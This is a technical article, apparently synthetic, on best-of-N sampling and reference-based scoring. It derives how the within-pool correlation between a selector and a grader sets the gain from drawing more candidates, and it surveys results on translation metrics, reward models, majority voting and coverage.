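# Reward-model selection and reference-based scoring: when extra inference compute pays off

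## Candidate pools, selectors and graders

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better outputs from an AI model without further training. The system draws N outputs for one prompt, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. The method works with chat models, translation systems, code generators and image generators, because each can produce many different outputs from one input. It is a form of test-time scaling (also called inference-time scaling), which means spending more computation when the model is used instead of building a larger model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, distinguish such parallel sampling from serial scaling, in which the model writes one much longer output. They attribute the appeal of parallel sampling to its simplicity and the fact that existing models need no extra training for it.

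Every best-of-N experiment uses a selector, the metric or model that picks one output from the N candidates, and a grader, the metric, test or human judgement later used to evaluate that output. The two are usually different, and both are proxies for true quality, meaning what the user wants from the output. Extra samples raise the reported score only to the extent that the outputs the selector picks are also good by the grader's standard.

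### Drawing the pool and picking from it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number $\ell_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the decoding program turns these numbers into probabilities. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, give the usual rule, in which each token gets a weight of $e^{\ell_i/T}$:

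$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$ is the temperature. A token whose number is 1 higher than a rival's is 2.7 times as likely as that rival at $T=1$, 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.5$, and only 1.6 times as likely at $T=2$. Greedy decoding ignores the lottery and always takes the most probable token, so it yields essentially one text per prompt. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and one different word early on can send the rest of the text somewhere else. (Image generators typically get their variety from the random noise in which each image begins.)

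For translation, the procedure of Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, is typical:

1. The model translates the source sentence N times, independently and with the same settings. These N outputs are the candidate pool.
2. A scoring network assigns each candidate a number.
3. The program returns the candidate with the largest number and discards the others.

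For a prompt $x$, candidates $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and selector $r$, the program returns the $y_i$ that maximizes $r(x,y_i)$. Tan and colleagues varied N from 1 to 1,024. The model processes the prompt only once, but the compute needed to write and score candidates grows in proportion to N, while each further candidate adds less expected reward than the one before, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes.

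Adding candidates to the pool never lowers the selector's highest score, but it may lower the grader's score for the candidate the selector picks.

### What can do the scoring

The oldest automatic scores count what an output shares with a reference, which is a stored human answer. BLEU, long the standard in translation, counts shared word sequences. ROUGE does much the same for summaries, and chrF counts short runs of characters. These scores are transparent and take little compute, but they penalize a good answer that uses different words. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) points out that a reference is only one of many valid translations, and that it is no longer reliably the best one. In the annotation campaigns of WMT, the field's yearly translation competition, the paper found that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three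 pairs in 2024.

Trained reference-based metrics replace the counting with a neural network. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes two leading ones, xCOMET and MetricX. xCOMET computes a quality score from the source, the translation and the reference, and MetricX predicts an error score from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Both can give a good score to a paraphrase that BLEU would penalize. But they can also miss errors. When Kim and colleagues replaced the names in a reference with other names, none of the eight widely used metrics they tested reliably detected the change.

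Both networks have siblings that do without the reference and judge the translation against the source alone. Translation researchers call this quality estimation. Its counterpart for chat models is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. People find it hard to put a number on a response and much easier to say which of two they like better, so developers usually collect comparisons and fit the numbers to them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

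$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, people should choose each one half the time. With a difference of 1, people should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3, 95% of the time. To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under the formula.

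The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt would fit the data equally well. A response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. This doesn't affect best-of-N, because the selector only compares candidates for the same prompt. Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists at all when people supply only comparisons. They prefer to grade by win rate, the share of pairings in which a judge prefers the returned response to one from a comparison model.

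Some tasks have answers that can be checked directly. An answer key settles a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, and a proof checker settles a formal proof. Unit tests (small programs that run code and compare its behaviour with what users expect) partly settle whether code works, but they can reject working code and accept code that a project's maintainers would not merge. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of problems that models often failed in that benchmark of real software issues. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had project maintainers review AI-written code changes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them.

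Human ratings come closest to true quality for open-ended text, but they are slow and expensive. Tan and colleagues paid four bilingual annotators to mark errors and give overall scores, and could afford only 50 segments per model size, rated only at N = 1 and N = 1,024. Raters also disagree with one another, so even human ratings are noisy.

### Selecting without the answer

Reference-based metrics can grade candidates, but a deployed system can rarely use them to select one. A user who asks for a translation does not have one yet, and a system that already had a good human translation could return it. Emadi (2026) writes in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that "In production there is no answer key." Proof checkers and prewritten unit tests are exceptions because they can check a new candidate without a reference answer. Otherwise, the selector has to be a reward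 model, a quality-estimation metric or some comparison among the candidates.

In experiments, researchers have the references and can use them to find out how well a perfect selector could do. Oracle selection means selecting with the grader itself, which gives the highest graded score the pool allows. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, did this for text in a particular user's style, choosing the candidate that had the most in common with what the user actually wrote. Headroom is the graded score of oracle selection minus that of a single sample.

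On tasks with right and wrong answers, the oracle's score is called coverage, or pass@N. It is the share of problems for which at least one candidate in the pool is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish coverage from precision, the ability to identify the correct samples in the pool. If each of $N$ candidates is correct with probability $p$, independently of the rest, coverage for that problem is $1-(1-p)^N$. In Emadi's worked example, $p$ is 0.2 and ten candidates give 89% coverage, but a selector that picks a correct candidate 65% of the time when the pool contains one returns a correct answer only 58% of the time overall.

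Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is a common selector that needs no model trained to judge correctness. It returns the most frequent final answer in the pool, even if that answer has less than half the votes. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 solutions to each of 120 competition problems from the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. A single solution was right 75.6% of the time, and voting raised this to 78.3%, against coverage of 91.7%.

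Voting is useless for translations, where hardly any two candidates match word for word. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, extends the idea to such cases by returning the candidate most similar on average to the others, under a chosen metric $G$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G(y_j, y_i)$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates in place of the missing reference, so a metric such as BLEU or COMET can help select an output. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that MBR reduces to majority voting when the metric gives 1 for an identical final answer and 0 for anything else. MBR requires comparing each candidate with every other, which takes more than 16,000 comparisons for a pool of 128. The metric's faults also affect which candidate MBR selects.

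### An example with four candidates

Suppose a model samples four candidate translations of the German sentence *Wegen des Sturms fährt der Zug heute nicht*, whose reference translation is "Because of the storm, the train is not running today." The reward-model and human scores below are invented. The overlap score is twice the number of words a candidate shares with the reference, divided by their combined word count, times 100.

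| Candidate | Reward model | Word overlap | Human (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The train is running today because of the storm. | 0.6 | 94.7 | 20 |
| B. The train has been cancelled today owing to the storm. | 1.4 | 50.0 | 95 |
| C. Unfortunately, the train will not be running today because of the severe storm, so please plan another route. | 2.1 | 64.3 | 70 |
| D. The train does not drive today because of the storm. | −0.5 | 80.0 | 55 |
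| Average | 0.9 | 72.3 | 60 |

A different candidate wins on each score. Candidate A lacks only the word "not", which barely lowers its overlap score but reverses the meaning. Candidate B is accurate and idiomatic but shares just five words with the reference. Candidate C is polite and helpful, which people reward in a chat assistant, but it contains advice that is not in the German. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead of 0.7 over B predicts that people would prefer C about two times in three.

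With the reward model as selector, the system returns C. The human grader scores C 10 points above the average for a random draw from this pool, which is 60. The overlap grader scores it 8 points below its own average for a random draw. Oracle selection by the human would have returned B, for headroom of 35 points, of which the reward model achieved 10. Oracle selection by overlap would have returned A, the only translation that might lead a reader to go to the station. MBR with the overlap score doesn't use the reference, but it also returns A, because A has the highest average overlap score with the other three candidates (61.9, just ahead of 60.3 for D).

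Real systems show the same split. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in fourteen language pairs. Selecting among them with a quality-estimation metric from the COMET family raised the average xCOMET score from 82.3 with greedy decoding to 86.6, but lowered the chrF score from 57.2 to 51.7.

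### What doubling the pool buys

If the model in the example had drawn only A and D, the reward model would have chosen A. Doubling the pool to four changes the choice to C, which is 50 points better by the human's score but 30 points worse by overlap. The example covers only one sentence, so it doesn't show the average effect of doubling. Over many prompts, the gain from going from N to 2N samples with a given selector and grader depends largely on the within-pool correlation, which is how closely the two agree on the candidates for the same prompt. One can derive a formula for the gain from this correlation.

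Researchers have drawn five broad conclusions from the evidence, some of them compatible. Ma and colleagues hold that good answers are already in the pool and that the bottleneck is finding them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) represents the view that heavy selection on a learned reward does harm, because quality rises and then falls as N increases. Sriraman and Block argue that learned reward models are good enough if the developer tunes N. Kovacs and colleagues attribute much of the reported improvement to metric interference, in which grading with the selector or a related metric inflates the evaluation. Tan and colleagues suspect that word-overlap scores understate improvement, because these scores stayed flat or slipped at large N while human raters saw clear gains.

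## How agreement between selector and grader sets the gain

In the train example, the reward model's choice gained 10 points with the human grader and lost 8 with the overlap grader. The difference arises because, within that pool of four, the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.46 with the human scores and −0.59 with the overlap scores. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Under fairly simple assumptions, the average gain from selection at any pool size is proportional to the correlation between the reward model's scores and the grader's.

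### Deriving the formula

Suppose that a model's possible outputs for one prompt have grader scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Put the selector's scores into standard units, so that a candidate with $z=0$ is average and a candidate with $z=1$ is one standard deviation above average. This leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. Suppose also that the two scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Each score then follows a bell curve, and a scatter plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud. The derivation takes three steps:

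1. For jointly normal scores, the average grader score of candidates with selector score $z$ lies on a straight line, $\mu+\rho\sigma z$.
2. The selector returns the candidate with the largest $z$. Write $M_N$ for the average value of the largest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
3. Because the relation is a straight line, putting the average $z$ of the pick into it gives the average grader score of the pick.

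$$\mathbb{E}[\text{grader score of the pick}]=\mu+\rho\,\sigma M_N$$

The gain over a single sample is therefore the product of the agreement between selector and grader ($\rho$), the standard deviation of the grader's scores across candidates ($\sigma$), and the expected distance of the top-ranked of $N$ candidates above the mean, in standard deviations ($M_N$). If grader scores for a prompt average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a selector with $\rho=0.5$ and 16 candidates returns an output that scores 68.8 on average. Oracle selection ($\rho=1$) would return one that scores 77.7 on average.

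*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gets the same result by building the selector's score from the grader's score plus random noise. Landesberg defines recovery as the selector's gain divided by the gain from oracle selection. The factor $\sigma M_N$ appears in both gains and cancels, so recovery equals $\rho$. A selector with a correlation of 0.3 therefore recovers 30% of the oracle gain, whether there are 4 candidates or 4,000.

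### What the numbers look like

There is no simple exact expression for $M_N$, but numerical integration gives it to many decimal places, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values up to $N=200$. Multiplying them by $\rho$ gives the gain in standard deviations of the grader's score:

| Within-pool correlation | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oracle selection) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.34 |
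| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.23 |

A selector whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the grader's needs 32 candidates to match oracle selection from 4. At a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 2,000, because $M_N$ must reach 3.43. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that puts $M_N$ at 3.44 for $N=2{,}000$. Extra candidates don't improve the result when the correlation is zero, and they make it increasingly worse when the correlation is negative.

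A better selector can replace a lot of extra sampling. With 4 candidates, raising the selector's correlation with the grader from 0.3 to 0.5 gives almost the same gain as keeping the correlation at 0.3 and drawing 16 candidates.

Doubling the pool from $N$ to $2N$ candidates adds $\rho\sigma(M_{2N}-M_N)$ to the gain. Going from one candidate to two adds $0.56\rho\sigma$, while going from 32 to 64 adds $0.27\rho\sigma$ and requires 32 times as many extra candidates. At a correlation of 0.3, those 32 extra candidates add 0.08 of a standard deviation.

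Papers often replace $M_N$ with $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. *From Curiosity to Caution* justifies this on the grounds that $M_N$ never exceeds this value and the difference between them shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. But the difference shrinks slowly, and the approximation is 62% too high at $N=4$ and still 23% too high at $N=64$. Using it to calculate how many candidates are needed to match oracle selection from 4 gives 256 instead of 32 at a correlation of 0.5, and nearly five million instead of 2,000 at 0.3. The approximation describes the shape of the curve at large $N$ but estimates the size of the gain poorly at the values of $N$ people normally use.

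As the number of candidates $N$ grows, the selector's score for the pick rises faster than the grader's. With a correlation of 0.5 and 64 candidates, the selector scores the pick 2.34 standard deviations above average, and the grader scores it 1.17 above. The gap widens even though the grader's score never falls, so a widening gap is normal for any imperfect selector and doesn't by itself show that selection has gone too far.

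### Why only the ranking within a pool counts

Researchers often report a correlation computed over all answers to all prompts together, which can be much higher than the within-pool correlation in the formula.

A selector could give 90 to every answer to an easy arithmetic question and 30 to every answer to a hard one. Most answers to the easy question are right and most answers to the hard one are wrong, so the selector agrees well with the grader across both questions. But it gives the same score to every candidate for a given question, so it has to choose among them at random, and the gain is zero.

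Scorers of this type exist in translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics that researchers entered in the 2024 WMT competition to check the methods for ranking metrics. One of them scores translations from the source text alone, so every translation of a segment gets the same score. It can learn which segments tend to be translated badly, but it can't help choose among translations of the same segment.

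The covariance of selector score $S$ and grader score $G$, which is the numerator of their correlation, splits into two parts. Write $\bar S_x$ and $\bar G_x$ for the average scores of the answers to prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,G)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar S_x,\bar G_x)}_{\text{which prompts go well}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,G\mid x)\big]}_{\text{which answers are better}}$$

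Best-of-N uses only the second part. Landesberg shows that, as a result, any correlation over all answers strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0 to 100%.

Landesberg then measured the two correlations for GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from versions of Llama, and each answer had a stored reference score. The judge's correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 over all answers and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so most of the apparent agreement was about which prompts had good answers. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

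The formula would give a recovery of 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties. The judge could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but gave only about 20 distinct scores, and two or more answers nearly always tied for the top score. Scores bunched like this can't reach as far above their average as scores on a bell curve would, so the effective $M_N$ is smaller than the tabulated one.

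A further test on 500 prompts used five judges, and here the formula does well:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Within-pool correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-pool correlation for every judge. The correlation over all answers overestimates recovery for every judge, by 11 to 23 points. Recovery was much further from the within-pool correlation in a pilot where all four answers came from one model, the usual setup for best-of-N. There the correlation was 0.29 and recovery only 2.2%. The pilot had 24 prompts, too few to tell whether the formula fails in that setting or the sample was unlucky.

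Rescaling the scores doesn't improve selection. Landesberg used an increasing curve to map each judge's scores onto the reference scale. This raised the correlation over all answers by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 points), because an increasing curve keeps the candidates in the same order.

Some translation metrics show a similar drop. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) compared metrics with expert human error scores on English–German translations from WMT 2023. For one version of xCOMET, the correlation was 0.71 over all translations and 0.46 when they computed it separately for each source text and averaged the results. For CometKiwi, a quality-estimation metric, it fell from 0.57 to 0.41, while for BLEU it rose from 0.19 to 0.30. They suggest that BLEU's correlation rose because BLEU is meant for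 comparing translations of the same source, whereas the neural metrics typically learn to predict the quality of one translation at a time.

The within-pool correlation also depends on the pool. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to the candidates, the same GPT-5 judge's recovery rose from 21% to 67%, because almost any judge can avoid such an answer. A figure measured on a mixture of strong and weak systems is therefore likely to overstate how well a judge will select among 64 similar outputs from one good model.

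### A scaling law from four measured quantities

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) based their account of best-of-N on this relation and checked it against measured curves. The task was to write in a particular user's style across five kinds of text: news headlines, scholarly paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Given examples of the user's earlier writing, a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated up to 30 candidates per query. The grader was the average of two ROUGE scores, so "quality" in their results means word overlap with what the user actually wrote.

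They begin with a ceiling on oracle selection. Assume that the grader's scores $G_i$ are sub-Gaussian, meaning that very high and very low scores are no more common than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ would allow. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i (G_i-\mu)]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\lambda (G_i-\mu)}\Big]\;\le\;N e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

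The first inequality combines two facts: the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, and the largest of $N$ positive numbers is at most their sum. The second is the sub-Gaussian assumption. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\lambda$, which is $\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i G_i]\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

This is an upper bound and doesn't guarantee any growth, since a pool of identical candidates also satisfies it. The measured oracle curves had the same shape as the bound once Zhang and He fitted the constant. On the paper titles and product reviews, oracle selection from roughly five to ten candidates beat a model fine-tuned on each user's writing.

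Their correlation lemma extends the ceiling to imperfect selectors. It is the formula derived above with $c\sqrt{\ln N}$ in place of $M_N$, where $c$ is a constant:

$$U(N)\approx\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Real selectors have different correlations for different users and queries, so the next step was to average. Zhang and He looked at two ordinary reward models, both trained to predict ROUGE. One was a pooled model trained on all users' data, and the other was a separate model for each user. They summarized each with four quantities:

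- $\alpha$, the collapse rate, is the share of users for whom the reward model's correlation with the grader is below 0.1, typically because it gives nearly every candidate the same score.
- $\beta$ is the share of the remaining queries on which the within-pool correlation is negative.
- $\bar\rho_+$ is the average correlation on the queries where it is not negative.
- $\bar\rho_-$ is the average correlation on the queries where it is negative.

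Collapsed users gain nothing, and the other queries gain or lose according to the lemma. The average is

$$\bar U(N)\approx\bar\mu+(1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\bar\rho_+-\beta|\bar\rho_-|\big]\,\bar\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

The pooled model did worst on headlines and paper titles. On titles, 17% of users had collapsed, and 46% of queries had a negative correlation, averaging −0.261. The other queries averaged 0.300. The law then gives an effective correlation of 0.83 × (0.54 × 0.300 − 0.46 × 0.261), or 0.035. At that correlation, thirty candidates should add about 0.07 of a standard deviation, which is consistent with the nearly flat measured curve. The separate models had a higher average correlation but did worse than the pooled model on the product-review task, where a quarter of their users collapsed.

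Zhang and He call a negative correlation on a query "reward hacking", which seems too strong a term for the 46% figure. A selector with no information about title quality would have a negative correlation on about half of the queries by chance. With roughly 17 distinct titles per query, chance would also produce correlations of about 0.20 in either direction, only somewhat smaller than the measured ones. Most of the 46% probably reflects a reward model with little information about titles, plus some queries on which it did systematically score worse titles higher. The headline task provides better evidence of harm. When the generator received both a description of the user and examples of the user's writing, selection by the pooled model lowered ROUGE from 0.376 for a random pick to 0.316. Oracle selection reached 0.594, so the drop is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.28.

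Negative correlations also matter less than you might expect from how often they occur. For the Reddit posts, the pooled model had negative correlations on 43% of the queries whose candidates were close in ROUGE, but on only 8% of those whose candidates differed widely. A wrong choice makes little difference when the candidates are nearly equal. The law multiplies an average correlation by an average spread, so it doesn't account for this pattern and will tend to understate the gain.

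Across 15 combinations of task and reward model, the predicted and measured ROUGE scores differed by 2.9% on average, which is the basis for Zhang and He's claim of a fit within 3%. The average error was higher for the pooled model, at 4.4%, and the largest error, on headlines, was 8.8%. Zhang and He took the four quantities from the reward models' scores but fitted the scale $c\bar\sigma$ to each task's oracle curve, so the law predicts what fraction of a known headroom a selector will get. The errors are also percentages of the whole ROUGE score, most of which a random pick would get anyway. In one set of results for abstracts, oracle selection scored only about 12% higher than a random pick, so a 3% error would be a quarter of that difference. Still, the predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variance along the curve in 13 of the 15 cases, and the other two curves were nearly flat,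 so they had little variance to explain.

### A reward model that also predicts its own error

The remedy in *Test-Time Personalization* is a separate reward model for each user that outputs two numbers for a candidate: a predicted score $m$ and a variance $s^2$, which expresses how far off the prediction is likely to be. If $y$ is the candidate's actual ROUGE score, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\log s^2+\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

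Ordinary training minimizes $(y-m)^2$ alone. If a user's scores are all similar and hard to predict, the easiest way to do that is to predict the average every time, which is called collapse. With the new formula, the network can raise $s^2$ for examples it can't fit, which reduces their influence on $m$. A second term in the training objective trains the model to rank high-scoring candidates correctly. The program uses only $m$ to select candidates. Zhang and He tried several ways of also using the variance, such as subtracting a multiple of $s$ from the predicted score, but none improved on $m$ alone.

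Averaged over the five tasks, collapse affected 15% of users with ordinary separate models and none with the new model. The share of queries with negative correlations fell from 25% to 6%, and the effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61. Zhang and He report that, with 30 candidates, the new model closed 51% to 84% of the gap between a random pick and oracle selection. That range matches their results for two alternative ways of prompting the generator. With the main prompting method, the model closed about 49% of the gap for headlines, close to that task's effective correlation of 0.47, as the formula predicts.

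ROUGE was both the grader and the training target, so the results show that a network can learn to predict a user's word choices, but not that users would prefer the selected texts. On headlines, Zhang and He also graded the picks by similarity of meaning, using another network. The new model still beat a random pick, by 6%, and the pooled model was still worse than random. But when they asked a strong general-purpose language model to rate headlines after reading the user's history, its ratings correlated with ROUGE at only 0.10. They conclude that general models can't judge personal style. The low correlation could also mean that ROUGE is a poor measure of style, and one can't tell without human ratings.

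### Where the assumptions break

Best-of-N chooses from the top of the selector's range, so the formula works only if the relation stays linear there. Zhang and He's training experiments suggest that overall correlation doesn't fully capture how well a selector ranks the top candidates. Two versions of their headline model had the same overall correlation with ROUGE, 0.916, but one gained 21% over a random pick, while the other, which had extra training on ordering high-scoring candidates, gained 39%. They say that reward models are usually less accurate in this region because good answers are rarer in the training data and the differences between them are subtler.

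Agrawal and colleagues found that the correlation between the version of xCOMET mentioned above and human scores fell from 0.46 among all translations of the same source to 0.25 among those with no major errors. For CometKiwi, it fell from 0.41 to 0.18.

Part of such a drop is arithmetic. Any correlation shrinks over a narrow range of scores, because there is less variation to explain and just as much noise. If two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation among the top tenth by selector score is only 0.23, but the formula still holds exactly. It holds because an extra point from the selector brings as many extra points from the grader, on average, at the top of the range as in the middle. Zhang and He assume that the correlation is the same over every part of the score range. Jointly normal scores don't satisfy that assumption, but the proof works as long as the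 average grader score rises in a straight line with the selector score. When they grouped headline candidates by predicted score, the average ROUGE of each group lay close to a straight line, except at the rare extremes.

The bell curve is a separate assumption, and it fails badly for a pass/fail grader, which has only two possible scores. If the line is straight but the selector's scores don't follow a bell curve, the formula still holds with a different value in place of $M_N$, as with the bunched scores of the GPT-5 judge. The share of headroom recovered may then differ from the correlation.

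The formula also cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. $M_N$ always increases with $N$, so for a given prompt the expected grader score keeps rising if the correlation is positive and keeps falling if it is negative. Averaging over prompts doesn't change this, because every prompt's gain is a fixed number multiplied by the same $M_N$. Zhang and He's law has the same limitation because its four quantities combine into a single slope. A rise followed by a fall requires a relation between the selector's score and true quality that isn't a straight line. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove, without assuming normal scores, that expected true quality must fall somewhere as the selector's score rises. For a late downturn, it must fall near the very top, since with 64 candidates about half of the picks come from the selector's highest 1%.

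## The view that good answers are already in the pool

A selector whose within-pool correlation with the grader is 0.1 recovers about a tenth of the headroom, regardless of the number of candidates. If real selectors are mostly that weak, models already write much better answers than their users receive, and a developer would gain more from a better selector than from a better generator. Ma and colleagues write that "the capability is in the generator, and the bottleneck is selection". The evidence for this view first came from mathematics and code in 2024, and researchers have since extended it to personal writing and professional work.

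### Coverage and selection in mathematics and code

Brown and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to generate 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, with the accuracy of three selection methods that didn't use the answer key: majority voting, taking the solution scored highest by a reward model called ArmoRM, and voting weighted by ArmoRM score. Between 100 and 10,000 samples per problem, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, or about 20 more problems, while the highest accuracy from any method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem.

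Sampling did much better when a program could check each candidate. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, at a time when the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. The benchmark's own tests checked the candidates, so the 56% is coverage, and a developer without such tests would fix fewer issues.

The stall in mathematics makes sense given how rare the extra correct solutions are. If 100 samples usually miss the answer to a problem, the model gets it right less than about 1% of the time. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is correct, and a selector accepts 99% of correct solutions and only 1% of incorrect ones. From a pool of 10,000, it accepts about 10 correct solutions and 100 incorrect ones, so a random pick from those it accepts is right 9% of the time. A selector that makes few mistakes on an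 even mixture of correct and incorrect solutions can therefore still pick a wrong one most of the time when correct solutions are this rare.

Coverage also counts some successes that no selector should be expected to find, because it treats a problem as solved if any final answer in the pool matches the key, even if the reasoning is wrong. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct solutions to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, by hand and found valid reasoning in 96. On problems that the model usually got wrong, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 solutions. Three of the other four came from a single problem with an incorrect answer key, which the 8B model had matched by making a mistake. The larger 70B model never matched that key in 10,000 attempts, so it got no credit for the problem.

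These checks support the view for GSM8K, but the most dramatic coverage figures come from MATH, where nobody graded the reasoning. The figure for Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, looks suspicious. Only 0.27% of its attempts at MATH problems were right, yet its coverage reached 57% at 10,000 samples. Many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, which a model can guess, so much of that 57% is probably luck. A selector that evaluated the reasoning would be right to reject solutions that were correct by luck.

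Bad code can also pass its tests by luck. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass or fail the same code on different runs, and 250 attempts create many chances for a bad patch to pass. Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis without those problems and got similar results, so inconsistent tests don't explain the rise to 56%.

Selectors have improved a lot since 2024. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Language-model critics rejected attempts that looked wrong, and a language-model comparator then judged the rest in pairs, without access to the benchmark's hidden tests. A single attempt fixed 67.0% of the issues, and coverage, the share fixed by at least one of the eight attempts, was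 79.0%. The selector reached 76.4%, closing 78% of the gap. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a similar selector raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, against coverage of 75.0%. This task is easier than the one Brown and colleagues set, because a correct solution found among eight attempts is usually not as rare as one in a thousand.

In another experiment, they took a fixed pool of attempts by the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, with coverage of 79.2%, and gave the comparator access to the code repository that the patches were meant to fix. With the candidates unchanged, better selection alone raised recovery from 24% to 40% of the headroom and the share of issues fixed from 67.0% to 69.6%.

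### The ceiling on majority voting

Majority voting has a limit that no amount of sampling can overcome. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive it from the law of large numbers. Let $p_x(a)$ be the probability that the model gives final answer $a$ to problem $x$, and let $c_x$ be the correct answer. As the pool grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Averaged over problems,

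$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\text{voting accuracy}=\Pr_x\Big[\arg\max_a p_x(a)=c_x\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, and it doesn't depend on $N$.

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, and gives many different wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten samples will include a correct answer 97% of the time. But a vote over a large pool will almost always return the common mistake, so extra samples make the returned answer less likely to be correct. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the correct answer would almost always win that vote, even though the model would still be wrong on 70% of samples.

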